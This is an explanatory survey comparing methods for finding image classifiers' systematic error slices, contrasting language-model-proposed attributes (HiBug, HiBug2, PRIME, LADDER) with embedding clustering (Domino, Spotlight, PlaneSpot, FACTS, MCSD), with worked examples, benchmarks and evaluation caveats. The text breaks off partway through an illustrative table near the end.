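# Finding a vision model's systematic errors: attributes proposed by language models compared with clustering of embeddings

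## What an error slice is and the two ways to look for one

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "landbird" or "waterbird". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, which is the share of labelled images it gets right when tested on images not used in its training. Accuracy doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. A classifier with 96% accuracy may make mistakes across every sort of picture, or it may handle ordinary pictures almost perfectly and repeatedly fail on one particular sort. Researchers call the second pattern a systematic error, and they have built two families of automated methods for finding it. One starts with a list of features that might matter, now usually written by a language model, and measures the error rate for each. The other groups similar errors and then works out what each group has in common.

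A small invented example will serve for both. Suppose a developer tests a bird classifier on 1,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over land | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Landbirds over water | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Waterbirds over water | 220 | 11 | 5% |
| Waterbirds over land | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The classifier is 96% accurate, but waterbirds over land make up 4% of the photographs and 40% of the mistakes. Even if it got every one of these photographs wrong, its accuracy would only drop to 93.6%, which still looks respectable. The classifier probably learned to rely on the background because most waterbirds in the training photographs were on water. Such a misleading shortcut is usually called a spurious correlation.

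Real classifiers behave much like this. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network on a bird dataset with this flaw built in. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups of bird and background. On a second task, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Nobody can compute worst-group accuracy without knowing which groups to look at.

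### The terms

An error slice is a group of images that share a describable feature and on which the model does markedly worse than average. Formal definitions differ in what they compare the slice with. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images that have an attribute with images of the same class that lack it. For waterbirds over land, that comparison is 40% error against 5% for waterbirds over water. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares the slice with its whole class, so the comparison becomes 40% against 10.4% for all waterbirds.

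"Markedly worse" also needs a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff affects which groups count as error slices. In *LADDER*, Ghosh and colleagues count a slice when its error rate exceeds that of the class by at least 10%. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) require accuracy 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy. The landbirds over water have an error rate about 13 points above that of landbirds in general, so they are an error slice under the LADDER rule if its 10% means percentage points. They are not one under the HiBug2 rule, because their accuracy of 85% is only 11 points below the overall 96%.

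The describable feature matters as much as the error rate. A group made up of only the 40 mistakes would have a 100% error rate, but the developer would learn nothing from it. Coherence is the degree to which the images in a slice share one feature that people can name. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues say that a useful method must find slices with both high error rates and coherence.

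Chen and colleagues distinguish an attribute, a visual characteristic such as "background", from a tag, one of its possible values, such as "water" or "forest". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, arranged so that similar items lie close together. CLIP is a widely used model that places images and texts in one shared embedding space, so a photograph of a gull lies near the phrase "a photo of a gull". Several methods use this property to describe a group of images in words.

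### The same failure, approached from both ends

An attribute-first method names attributes and tags images with them before it looks for groups with high error. For the bird classifier, a language model might suggest background, posture, lighting and the bird's size. A second model that can read images then tags every photograph for each attribute. A program computes the error rate for every tag and combination of tags, and finds 16 errors among the 40 images tagged "waterbird, background: land". The slice already has a name, and its error rate takes into account the 24 images that the classifier got right. But the method will miss this slice if the language model never suggests background, and if the tagging model often mistakes a lake shore for land, the measured error rate will move towards the average.

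A cluster-first method groups images by embedding and model error, then describes the groups. A program turns each photograph into an embedding and looks for regions where mistakes are concentrated. The 16 misclassified waterbirds over land may lie close together, because pictures of forests resemble one another. A person or a captioning model then looks at the group and writes "waterbirds among trees", without anyone having had to think of backgrounds beforehand. But the embedding may just as well sort the pictures by species, with gulls in one place and ducks in another, and then the slice is split across several groups, none of which has an obvious name. If the method clustered only the mistakes, every group has an error rate of 100% by construction, so someone still has to measure the classifier's error rate on all waterbirds among trees in the full set.

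Chen and colleagues call the two orders of work "tag-then-slice" and "slice-then-tag". The distinction predates the language models that now do the naming. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described both approaches for X-ray classifiers in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups that matter and label the test images accordingly. In error auditing, a radiologist looks for a pattern in the mistakes, and clustering can help. They thought schema completion was limited by the understanding of whoever writes the list. Auditing avoids that limit but depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, and clustering depends on the important subgroups being separated in the embedding.

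That last condition is hard to meet. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes deep networks to ignore nuisance variables, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If such a difference causes the errors, the network's embedding may have discarded the information that clustering needs. The paper also points out that lists of recorded attributes cannot contain a cause that nobody recorded.

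### What the language model has to go on

Many methods fall between these two descriptions. A useful way to classify them is by what material the language model has been given when it proposes an attribute.

At one end, the language model is given only the task description, such as "a classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds". It proposes what generally goes wrong with bird photographs, because it has no information about this classifier or these photographs. Ghosh and colleagues place HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2, in this position and say that its suggestions are superficial as a result. Their criticism deserves some caution because they were promoting a competing method.

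In the next case, the language model has seen a sample of the dataset, for instance captions of all the images, but doesn't know which images the classifier got wrong. HiBug2 comes closest to this, though it uses images instead of captions. It asks a multimodal model direct questions about the task, and also shows it pairs of images from the dataset and asks for attributes that distinguish them. The proposed attributes can now reflect what is in the photographs (many bamboo forests, for example), but the classifier's errors are still not used until the counting starts.

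At the far end, the language model reads text chosen using the vision model's errors. In LADDER, a mixed method of this type, the language model reads the captions or radiology reports that best match the difference between images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong. As in an attribute-first method, the language model still proposes the attribute and a program tests it, but the search starts from the errors.

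Error-caption mining also starts from text selected using the classifier's errors, but it can work without attributes proposed by a language model. A captioning model describes the misclassified images, and a program extracts the words that are over-represented in those captions. In the bird example, the classifier gets 27 waterbirds wrong, 16 of them over land, and 233 right, 24 of them over land. If the captions always mentioned the forest, the word would appear in 59% of the captions for misclassified waterbirds and 10% of the others. Ghosh and colleagues give a real case from a keyword method called B2T, where "bamboo" scores highly because many misclassified waterbirds have bamboo behind them. This kind of mining can only return words that the captioner wrote, so it misses the failure if the captions mention the bird but not the trees.

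Some methods don't fit even this ordering. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, start with a classifier that has to predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", before it predicts a label. They then cluster its mistakes by which concepts it got wrong, so the naming comes before the clustering. They argue that most methods of either family explain a classifier's errors through another model, CLIP or a captioner, which is unconnected to how the classifier reached its answer and may add biases. Their method needs a classifier that predicts concepts first, and most classifiers in use don't have this structure.

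### Planted failures, known natural failures and unknown ones

Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that nobody has the full list of slices on which an ordinary model fails, so nobody can tell what a method missed. To test methods, they deliberately caused ("planted") failures, usually by building a false correlation into the training data.

Waterbirds is the best-known dataset with a planted failure. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, showing either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) puts the validation and test sets at 1,199 and 5,794 images. In both, half the birds of each class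 appear on each background, so that there are enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set in practice would normally be as skewed as the training data. Slice discovery is therefore easier on this benchmark than in practice, because waterbirds on land make up half of all the waterbirds in the validation set.

MetaShift, by Liang and Zou (2022), uses unedited photographs. It sorts pictures from an existing annotated collection into 12,868 sets across 410 classes, with each set showing a class in a particular context, such as "cat with sink". In its cat-and-dog task, a classifier has to tell the two animals apart when most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors. The experimenters plant the failure by deciding how many pictures of outdoor cats and indoor dogs to include. When they cut those pictures from 12% to 1% of 1,700 training images,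 the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained model fell from 71.5% to 56.2%.

CelebA has been used to study both natural and planted failures. It holds more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, and the usual task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Nobody planted this imbalance, so the failure on blond men is a natural one with labels, although papers often list it with the planted failure in Waterbirds. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the same photographs to plant a failure. They trained a necktie detector on a subset in which neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8. Among people without neckties, the detector was right 99.1% of the time overall and 51.9% when the person wore glasses.

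A planted failure comes with an answer key, that is, labels for the images in the slices a method is supposed to find. This allows a score. The usual one is Precision@k, which Ghosh and colleagues write as

Precision@k = (1/l) Σᵢ maxⱼ Pₖ(sᵢ, ŝⱼ)

where l is the number of true slices and Pₖ(sᵢ, ŝⱼ) is the share of the top k images in reported slice ŝⱼ that belong to true slice sᵢ. Each true slice gets the score of its best match, and the average of those scores is the result. If all of the top ten images in some reported slice show people with glasses and no necktie, Precision@10 for that slice is 100%.

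The problem with planted failures is that they tend to be simple. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes the existing benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, as mostly simplified spurious correlations. These benchmarks are also famous, so a language model that suggests "background" for a bird classifier may be repeating text about Waterbirds from its training data. Ghosh and colleagues sensibly kept dataset names and words like "water" and "background" out of their prompts, but that cannot remove what the model learned in training.

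Chest tubes in X-rays are the standard example of a natural failure that researchers have already identified and labelled. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube, or drain, into the chest. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, after a radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no tube. They labelled the tubes and measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without, who are untreated and therefore in more danger. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap for another classifier, 0.85 against 0.77.

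The labels in ChestX-ray14 are less reliable than those in Waterbirds. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the diagnoses come from the text of radiology reports and were not verified image by image. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), chest tube labels are missing for patients without a pneumothorax. The same study found that pneumothorax classifiers did worse on one sex than the other, but the gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the test set for chest tubes. A method that reported sex as the failing attribute would have identified a real difference in error rates but mostly missed its cause.

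A developer with a new classifier faces natural failures, with no list of the true error slices to check results against. Chen and colleagues ran HiBug2 on three such classifiers, all of bear species, and reported 1,086, 499 and 384 error slices. Someone can look at a slice and judge whether it is real, or retrain the classifier on similar images and see whether it improves, but neither check shows what the method missed.

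### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Two methods being compared have to be applied to the same classifier. In the bear experiment, the worst 10% of slices overlapped by only 31% on average between the three classifiers, so two methods applied to different classifiers could disagree completely and both be right. Even the training settings matter. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, although average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 93.8%. Errors that large are much easier to find, so FACTS, a cluster-first method, begins by training a model to exaggerate its bias. A comparison with FACTS may therefore not involve an ordinary classifier.

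Methods also have to be compared on the same images. In the invented test set, 40 of the 260 waterbirds were over land, and the classifier got 16 of them wrong. Balancing the set as Waterbirds does would put 130 over land, and at the same error rate the classifier would get 52 wrong. A clustering method would then have more than three times as many errors to work with.

The number of reported slices is the easiest of the three to overlook. Precision@k takes the best match for each true slice, so reporting more slices can raise the score but never lower it. More slices also mean more flukes. If a classifier makes mistakes purely at random on 4% of images and a method checks 10,000 groups of ten images each, about 62 groups will contain three or more mistakes by chance, enough to pass the HiBug2 cutoff. An attribute-first method that counts every combination of three tags can easily reach that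 many groups, while the demonstration of Domino, a cluster-first method, is set to return ten slices. Chen and colleagues concede that the methods' differing workflows make direct and fair comparison difficult, and they call for a standard benchmark.

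## The case for clustering the errors first

The case for starting from the errors is that nobody can list in advance everything that might confuse a classifier. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) points out that methods that need labelled groups overlook any group the developer didn't think of. A developer who checks accuracy by age, sex and lighting will learn only about those three. In one of the paper's best examples, which uses text, the method searched the mistakes of a popular program that rates product reviews as positive or negative, and found a cluster of reviews written in Spanish. The program had learned only from English sentences and consistently rated the Spanish ones as negative. Few people would think to put "language" on a checklist for that dataset.

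The results were similar with photographs of faces. Among the errors of a classifier trained to predict perceived gender, the method found groups of side views, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The dataset had labels for age and race, which the method didn't use, but no labels for side views or shadows.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that a developer has to anticipate every relevant type of error to collect the relevant attributes. Using a language model to list the attributes makes the list longer, but errors that involve attributes not on the list can still be missed.

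D'Eon and colleagues recommend using their method alongside checks on known groups. They also warn that it can show that a classifier has a systematic error, but never that it has none.

### Domino: embed, slice, describe

Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is the cluster-first method most often used for comparison in later papers. It works from a set of labelled images and the classifier's predictions for them, without needing access to the classifier's internals.

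Domino first embeds the images. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP probably represents specialised images poorly, so for chest X-rays the researchers trained their own versions on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Domino then compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers.

The second step, slicing, assumes that the images come from a fixed number of hidden groups (25 in their experiments). Each group has a typical place in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, which means maximising

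ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the images and the inner one over the groups. P(Sⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to group j. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the image's embedding fits the group, and is highest near the group's centre. P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is how common the image's true label is in the group, and P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the same for the classifier's prediction. A standard algorithm alternates between using these products to assign images to groups and re-estimating each group from its members.

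Label and prediction are separate factors so that each group tends to contain one type of mistake. For example, waterbirds misclassified as landbirds end up in a different group from landbirds misclassified as waterbirds.

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose two groups of waterbird photographs are the same size. Group A centres on forest scenes, and the classifier calls 80% of its birds landbirds. Group B centres on water scenes, and the classifier makes that mistake 10% of the time. For simplicity, let the embedding be a single number, with A centred at 0, B centred at 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Because all the birds are waterbirds, the label factor is the same for both groups and cancels. The table gives the probability that each of four photographs belongs to group A, when the photograph's embedding is at the centre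 of its scene type.

| Photograph | Classifier | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest scene | wrong | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Forest scene | right | 88% | 62% | 0% |
| Water scene | wrong | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Water scene | right | 12% | 3% | 0% |

At γ = 0 the method sorts the photographs by scenery alone. At γ = 10 it sorts them by error, so group A collects mistakes from both forest and water that have nothing else in common. Group A also loses the forest photographs that the classifier got right, which makes the classifier look worse on forests than it is.

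Eyuboglu and colleagues nevertheless set γ to 10, which is less extreme than it looks in a real embedding because small visual differences multiply across 128 numbers. If each number made group A only 1.2 times as likely as group B, together they would favour A by about 14 billion to one. Raising the difference in predictions (80% against 10%, or 8 to 1) to the tenth power gives about one billion to one. They advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when the classifier does well on them, so somebody has to look at the slices before settling on a value. In their own demonstrations, they set it to 40 for one task and 20 for another.

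After fitting the groups, Domino keeps those where the labels and predictions differ most. Group A would rank high, since all its birds are waterbirds and the classifier gets only 20% of them right.

The third step describes each slice in words. Domino averages the embeddings of the images in the slice and subtracts the average for the class, which removes what waterbirds have in common. It then returns the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches what is left, perhaps "a photo of trees". The phrases come from a prepared list. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, the researchers used the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. Domino can therefore find a group that nobody thought of, but its description of the group is limited to what is on the list.

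In one demonstration, Eyuboglu and colleagues used an ordinary ImageNet classifier to detect cars. It made 155 mistakes on 50,000 images. Domino's slices included car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The images in a sixth slice had no common feature that the researchers could see.

### Domino's own evaluation

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings to measure how often Domino succeeds. Each consists of a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and labels for at least one slice where that classifier does badly. Of these settings, 984 use photographs from CelebA and ImageNet, 221 use chest X-rays, and 30 use recordings of brain activity.

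They planted the failures in three ways. For a rare slice, they cut one subclass to 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. For a correlation slice, they selected images so that the target and another attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8, as with the neckties and eyeglasses. For a noisy-label slice, they mislabeled 1% to 30% of a subclass. A setting counted only if the trained classifier's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere.

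Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. For photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 41.0% of correlation slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 34.7% of rare slices.

The researchers report that the best method they tested missed more than 60% of the slices. That result may understate its performance, because a trained classifier can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. To address this, the researchers also simulated classifiers that did badly on the chosen slice and made random mistakes everywhere else. Scores were often higher on these, though the simulated failures were also more severe.

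Rare slices were the hardest to find, although rare cases are a large part of the reason to use such a method. Weakly planted slices were also difficult. For correlation slices in photographs, Domino's clustering did worse than a baseline that simply groups images by true label and prediction, with all the false positives in one group and all the false negatives in another. This makes sense when the planted correlation is strong. If most of the people a model wrongly labels as wearing a necktie are wearing glasses, the false positives already form the slice. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, so clustering may be unnecessary for more than half of the benchmark. However, the baseline doesn't describe what it finds, so a person would still have to notice the glasses.

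The evidence for CLIP is also weaker for real classifiers than for simulated ones. With simulated classifiers, CLIP embeddings gave an average Precision@10 of 57% on photographs, 9 percentage points more than an embedding trained on images alone. With real trained classifiers, the two did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own internal embedding by nearly 15 points. The advantage on real classifiers therefore seems to come from using a broadly trained outside model, whether or not that model was trained on text.

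### Four other ways to form the groups

Spotlight is older than Domino and influenced its design. d'Eon and colleagues wanted to improve on GEORGE, a method that divides each class into clusters, because sorting every image into a cluster can split a region of high error between several of them. Spotlight instead searches the classifier's own embedding for one compact region where the errors are severe. Each image gets a weight

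kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where xᵢ is the image's embedding, μ is the centre of the region and τ controls how narrow it is. The program moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss, where loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The total weight has to stay above a minimum, usually 2% of the images. Without that minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst mistake. To find the next region, the program discounts the losses it has already covered and searches again.

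On faces and on ImageNet, the first region had a higher average loss than any of 50 ordinary clusters. But d'Eon and colleagues doubted that the method would suit a classifier with a strong spurious correlation. A network trained on Waterbirds may represent mostly the background, in which case no region of its embedding would separate the two kinds of bird.

Clustering is generally easier with fewer dimensions, so PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, compresses the classifier's embedding to two numbers and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. After clustering, it ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which keeps tiny clusters of failures and huge clusters with a few mistakes from coming first.

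The same researchers built a test in which they knew every failure. They generated pictures of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to fail on one to three chosen combinations by mislabelling those combinations in the training data. PlaneSpot recovered 88% of the failures, compared with 79% for Spotlight and 64% for Domino. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, PlaneSpot recovered 48%, Spotlight 14% and Domino 38%, even though the researchers used a looser definition of success. Every method did worse when a classifier had more failures, and many misses came from merging two or three failures into one group. Plumb and colleagues conclude that tests with a single planted failure, among which they count Domino's, may overstate how well the methods work.

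*FACTS* (2023) addresses a different problem. A classifier that relies only moderately on a false correlation still gets many of the exceptions right, so its errors show only part of the pattern. FACTS first trains a network under strong regularisation, a penalty that pushes it towards the simplest available rule, such as "grass means bird". The network then tends to misclassify the images that break the rule, and a mixture model can separate them. In that example, the method returned "bird in water" and "bird at sunset". It also returned a group of birds in grass, which a user can discard because the network's accuracy on it was 100%. On Waterbirds, precision stayed fairly stable even when measured over the top 642 images, the full number of exceptions in a slice. The developer still has to check that the real classifier makes the same errors.

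Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, introduced MCSD, the most recent of the four. They object that earlier methods only hope for coherence as a by-product of clustering and never aim for it directly. Their method links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the CLIP embedding. The compactness of a slice is the average number of those ten neighbours that are also in the slice, so the maximum is 10. The program then chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each image so as to maximise

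Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the image's loss and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. The first term rewards errors, the second rewards compactness, and λ sets the balance, much as γ does in Domino. With λ at 0, the slice it found among CelebA's blond people had an accuracy of 27.8% and a compactness of 2.94. With λ at 2, accuracy was 33.8% and compactness 8.09. Giving up six points of error severity bought a much more uniform set of pictures.

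Clustering that links neighbouring points into chains can follow a group that is stretched or curved in the embedding, which a method that assumes round clusters handles badly. Plumb and colleagues had seen this problem in their own two-dimensional maps, where several known failures appeared as small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm was unlikely to return.

### Mining captions of the errors

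*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the errors but does not cluster them. A person still has to interpret a heat map or a page of misclassified pictures, so the paper's method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), describes the errors in words by picking out terms that recur in captions of the misclassified images.

Many recurring terms will be useless. Captions of misclassified waterbirds will often contain "bird", but so will captions of the others. B2T therefore gives each keyword a CLIP score:

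score(a) = average similarity of a to the misclassified images − average similarity of a to the correctly classified images

Similarity here means how close the keyword's CLIP embedding is to the image's. If "forest" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the misclassified waterbirds and 0.21 to the rest, it scores 0.04. If "bird" has an average of 0.27 for both, it scores zero and drops out. The score compares the keyword with the images themselves, so it also partly protects against captions that mention things that aren't there.

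Kim and colleagues report that B2T recovered the gender bias in CelebA and the background bias in Waterbirds. On ImageNet, where nobody had planted a bias, it found a link between "bee" and "flower". A keyword like "flower" is easy to understand and suggests an experiment, but it doesn't give the classifier's error rate on all pictures with flowers. A single word also can't express a combination such as small birds in dim forests. Keywords can also be used with clustering, as in *FACTS*, which forms its slices by clustering and then names them with this keyword approach.

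### Clusters with nothing in common

The main objection to clustering is that similar embeddings don't guarantee a shared feature that matters. An embedding of a bird photograph reflects species, posture, background, lighting and photographic style, and the distance between two embeddings mixes all of these. Photographs of waterbirds over land share one feature but may differ in all the others.

Yu and colleagues found that in CelebA, the CLIP embeddings of blond men are more spread out than those of all blond people, with a variance of 39.6 compared with 36.2, even though blond men share an additional feature. Classifiers are known to fail on blond men, so a method that looks for tight clusters starts at a disadvantage on one of the field's standard examples.

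Domino's sixth car slice is an example of this. d'Eon and colleagues made the same complaint about GEORGE, where the faces in a cluster seemed to share little apart from their label. Domino's descriptions can also be wrong, because it always returns the closest phrase on its list, even when none fits.

Defenders reply that incoherence is a fault of particular embeddings and grouping rules, and that both can improve. The results for embeddings only partly support this, because CLIP did no better than an image-only model on trained classifiers. The 2025 results test the grouping rule better, because Yu and colleagues used the same CLIP embeddings for the different methods. They ran four of the methods on 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark. The table gives Precision@10.

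| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD beats Domino by 9 to 11 percentage points in every column, so a better grouping rule does help. On correlation slices, however, fewer than half of MCSD's ten most confident images belonged to the slice it was supposed to find. Yu and colleagues also report that MCSD has the highest compactness throughout, but this is weak evidence because the method maximises compactness.

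The rankings depend heavily on the set-up. PlaneSpot came first in its creators' tests but last in those by Yu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues gave it CLIP embeddings, whereas its creators designed it to use the classifier's own embeddings. Domino did worst on rare slices in the 2022 tests and on correlation slices in the 2025 tests.

Yu and colleagues found that the classifier did better on some of the benchmark's supposed error slices than it did overall, so they kept only the worst slice in each setting. If the 2022 evaluation counted such slices, some of the slices Domino missed were not real error slices.

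On CelebA, the improvement made the classifier's error easier for a user to recognise. The classifier labelled 76.4% of blond people correctly. Its accuracy was nearly the same on the two slices, at 33.8% on MCSD's and 34.6% on Domino's. But every picture the researchers sampled from MCSD's slice showed a man, compared with a little over half of those from Domino's. Domino's slice captured much of the same failure but included enough other pictures to make it hard to recognise.

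A second reply is that a slice only has to be clear enough to act on. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding images of blond men to the training data and retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% when they added the same number of random images. This is good evidence that the diagnosis was useful, although they picked the extra images using CelebA's existing labels for sex, which a developer with a new dataset wouldn't have. Uniform images also don't prove that a diagnosis is right. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a user study in which the number of images that matched a person's description did not predict whether the model failed on that group.

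The best example for clustering first comes from the non-blond people in CelebA. The classifier was right about 98.2% of them, but only 75.7% of those in MCSD's slice, which consisted of women in photographs that looked decades old. Yu and colleagues found no attribute for this in CelebA's annotations, so a search through the recorded attributes would have missed it. However, "vintage" is their own interpretation of the pictures, and they didn't measure the classifier's accuracy on other vintage photographs. The cause could be something that tends to come with old photographs, such as faded colour.

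## The case for naming attributes first

To check whether old photographs caused the errors on non-blond women, someone would have to tag every picture as old or recent and compare the error rates. Supporters of attribute-first methods would start with this tagging. When tags define a slice, people know from the start what it contains, and they can look for new images that fit the same description and collect more of them for training.

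In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) describe naming attributes first as putting interpretability first. They found, in CelebA and a collection of bird photographs, both with labelled attributes, that images sharing many attributes could be far apart in an embedding, and that close neighbours might share none.

PRIME doesn't use a language model to propose attributes. An image-tagging model writes tags for every picture, such as "orange", "grass" and "zoo", and a program tests combinations of up to four. One classifier of animal photographs recognised 82% of foxes but only 48% of foxes standing in dry grass. A combination S counts as a failure of class c only if it meets two conditions:

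A(S) ≤ A(c) − a, and A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + b for every tag t in S

Here A is the classifier's accuracy and a is the drop that counts as a failure. The value of b is usually 10 percentage points for pairs of tags, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four. The second condition removes tags that make no difference. For example, the classifier's accuracy on apes fell from 86% to 42% when the ape was black, hanging and on a branch. It was more accurate on pictures with only one or two of those tags.

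### HiBug

In *HiBug* (2023), Chen, Li and Xu used a language model to name attributes. For a classifier that detects lipstick in photographs of faces, they asked ChatGPT to list attributes that describe human appearance. It returned names such as "hair color" and "age".

ChatGPT can't see the dataset, so HiBug gets the possible values of each attribute from BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures. HiBug selects a few representative images and asks BLIP what colour the hair is, how old the person is, and so on. It uses clustering to select these images, but only to save time. BLIP then assigns one of the collected values to every image for each attribute. A program groups images with the same values and computes the classifier's accuracy on each group.

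HiBug also suggests a cause. It reports a rare case when a group has a high error rate and few training examples, and a spurious correlation when the classifier's predictions closely follow an attribute value. The researchers had trained the lipstick classifier on biased data, and HiBug reported that the classifier associated lipstick with being female.

Because each slice has a description, the researchers could look for matching images that they hadn't used to find the slice. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on these new images for slices where it had scored at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy.

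| Task | New images from all slices | New images from the worst slices |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 90.7% | 80.4% |
| Retail products | 77.8% | 53.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 87.3% | 77.4% |

The weaknesses were real in all three tasks, but only the retail slices kept a 20-point gap, while the gap in the other two tasks shrank by about half. Some of the worst slices had probably done badly partly by chance, which is a good reason to test every reported slice on new images. Rezaei and colleagues ran a similar check and found that the failures they had identified generalised well, especially with stricter thresholds. They point out that Domino offers no direct way to run this check from its descriptions alone.

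The descriptions also helped with collecting training data. For the retail classifier, the researchers added 500 images, most of them from slices where it did badly, and its error rate fell from 22.2% to 6.0%. The rate fell to 9.6% when the added images were chosen at random, and to 7.8% when they were chosen with Coreset, a standard method for deciding what to label.

A description can also prompt an image generator. The ImageNet classifier misclassified 37.2% of the pictures when the prompt included attributes of a weak slice, and 16.5% when it contained only the class name. Some of the difference may come from bad pictures, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may have difficulty matching both the class and the attributes. The pictures made with attributes were still useful for training. Training with 10,000 of them gave an error rate of 8.0% on real test images, compared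 with 8.8% for pictures made from class names.

### HiBug2, step by step

HiBug's attributes mostly describe the main object, and its tags can overlap. In one dataset, the age tags included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar pictures of teenagers could end up in three different slices. Chen and colleagues designed HiBug2 to fix both problems.

HiBug2 first has a multimodal model propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. Whole-image attributes include lighting and sharpness. The model proposes some attributes in answer to direct questions, such as what could make one class look like another. It also receives pairs of images that show the same kind of object, along with the current list of attributes, and adds any attribute that distinguishes the two images.

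In the second step, the model lists possible tags for each attribute before it sees the data, so that quirks of the dataset don't determine the categories. An attribute such as "is occluded" gets the tags "yes" and "no", and attributes of things that may be absent also get "not visible". The model then looks at a sample of the validation images and adds any missing tags. In the third step, it assigns every image one tag per attribute from the finished lists.

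The fourth step is to count errors for combinations of tags. The timing tests used up to 72 attributes. If each had four tags, there would be about 3.8 million possible combinations of three. HiBug2 therefore searches breadth-first, counting all single tags, then pairs, then triples. Adding a tag can never increase the number of images in a slice, so once a slice has fewer than 10 images, the program can discard it and every longer combination that contains it.

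Accuracy doesn't behave this way. A classifier may do well on waterbirds overall and badly on waterbirds over land, so the program can't skip a branch just because accuracy is high at the top. It can remove uninformative slices only after counting. HiBug2 removes slices on which the classifier does better than on their parents, which are the combinations left when one of a slice's tags is taken away.

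The 260 waterbirds from the invented test set can show how this works. Suppose the attributes are background (land or water), light (bright or dim) and size (large or small), and the classifier makes these mistakes:

| Background | Bright, large | Bright, small | Dim, large | Dim, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
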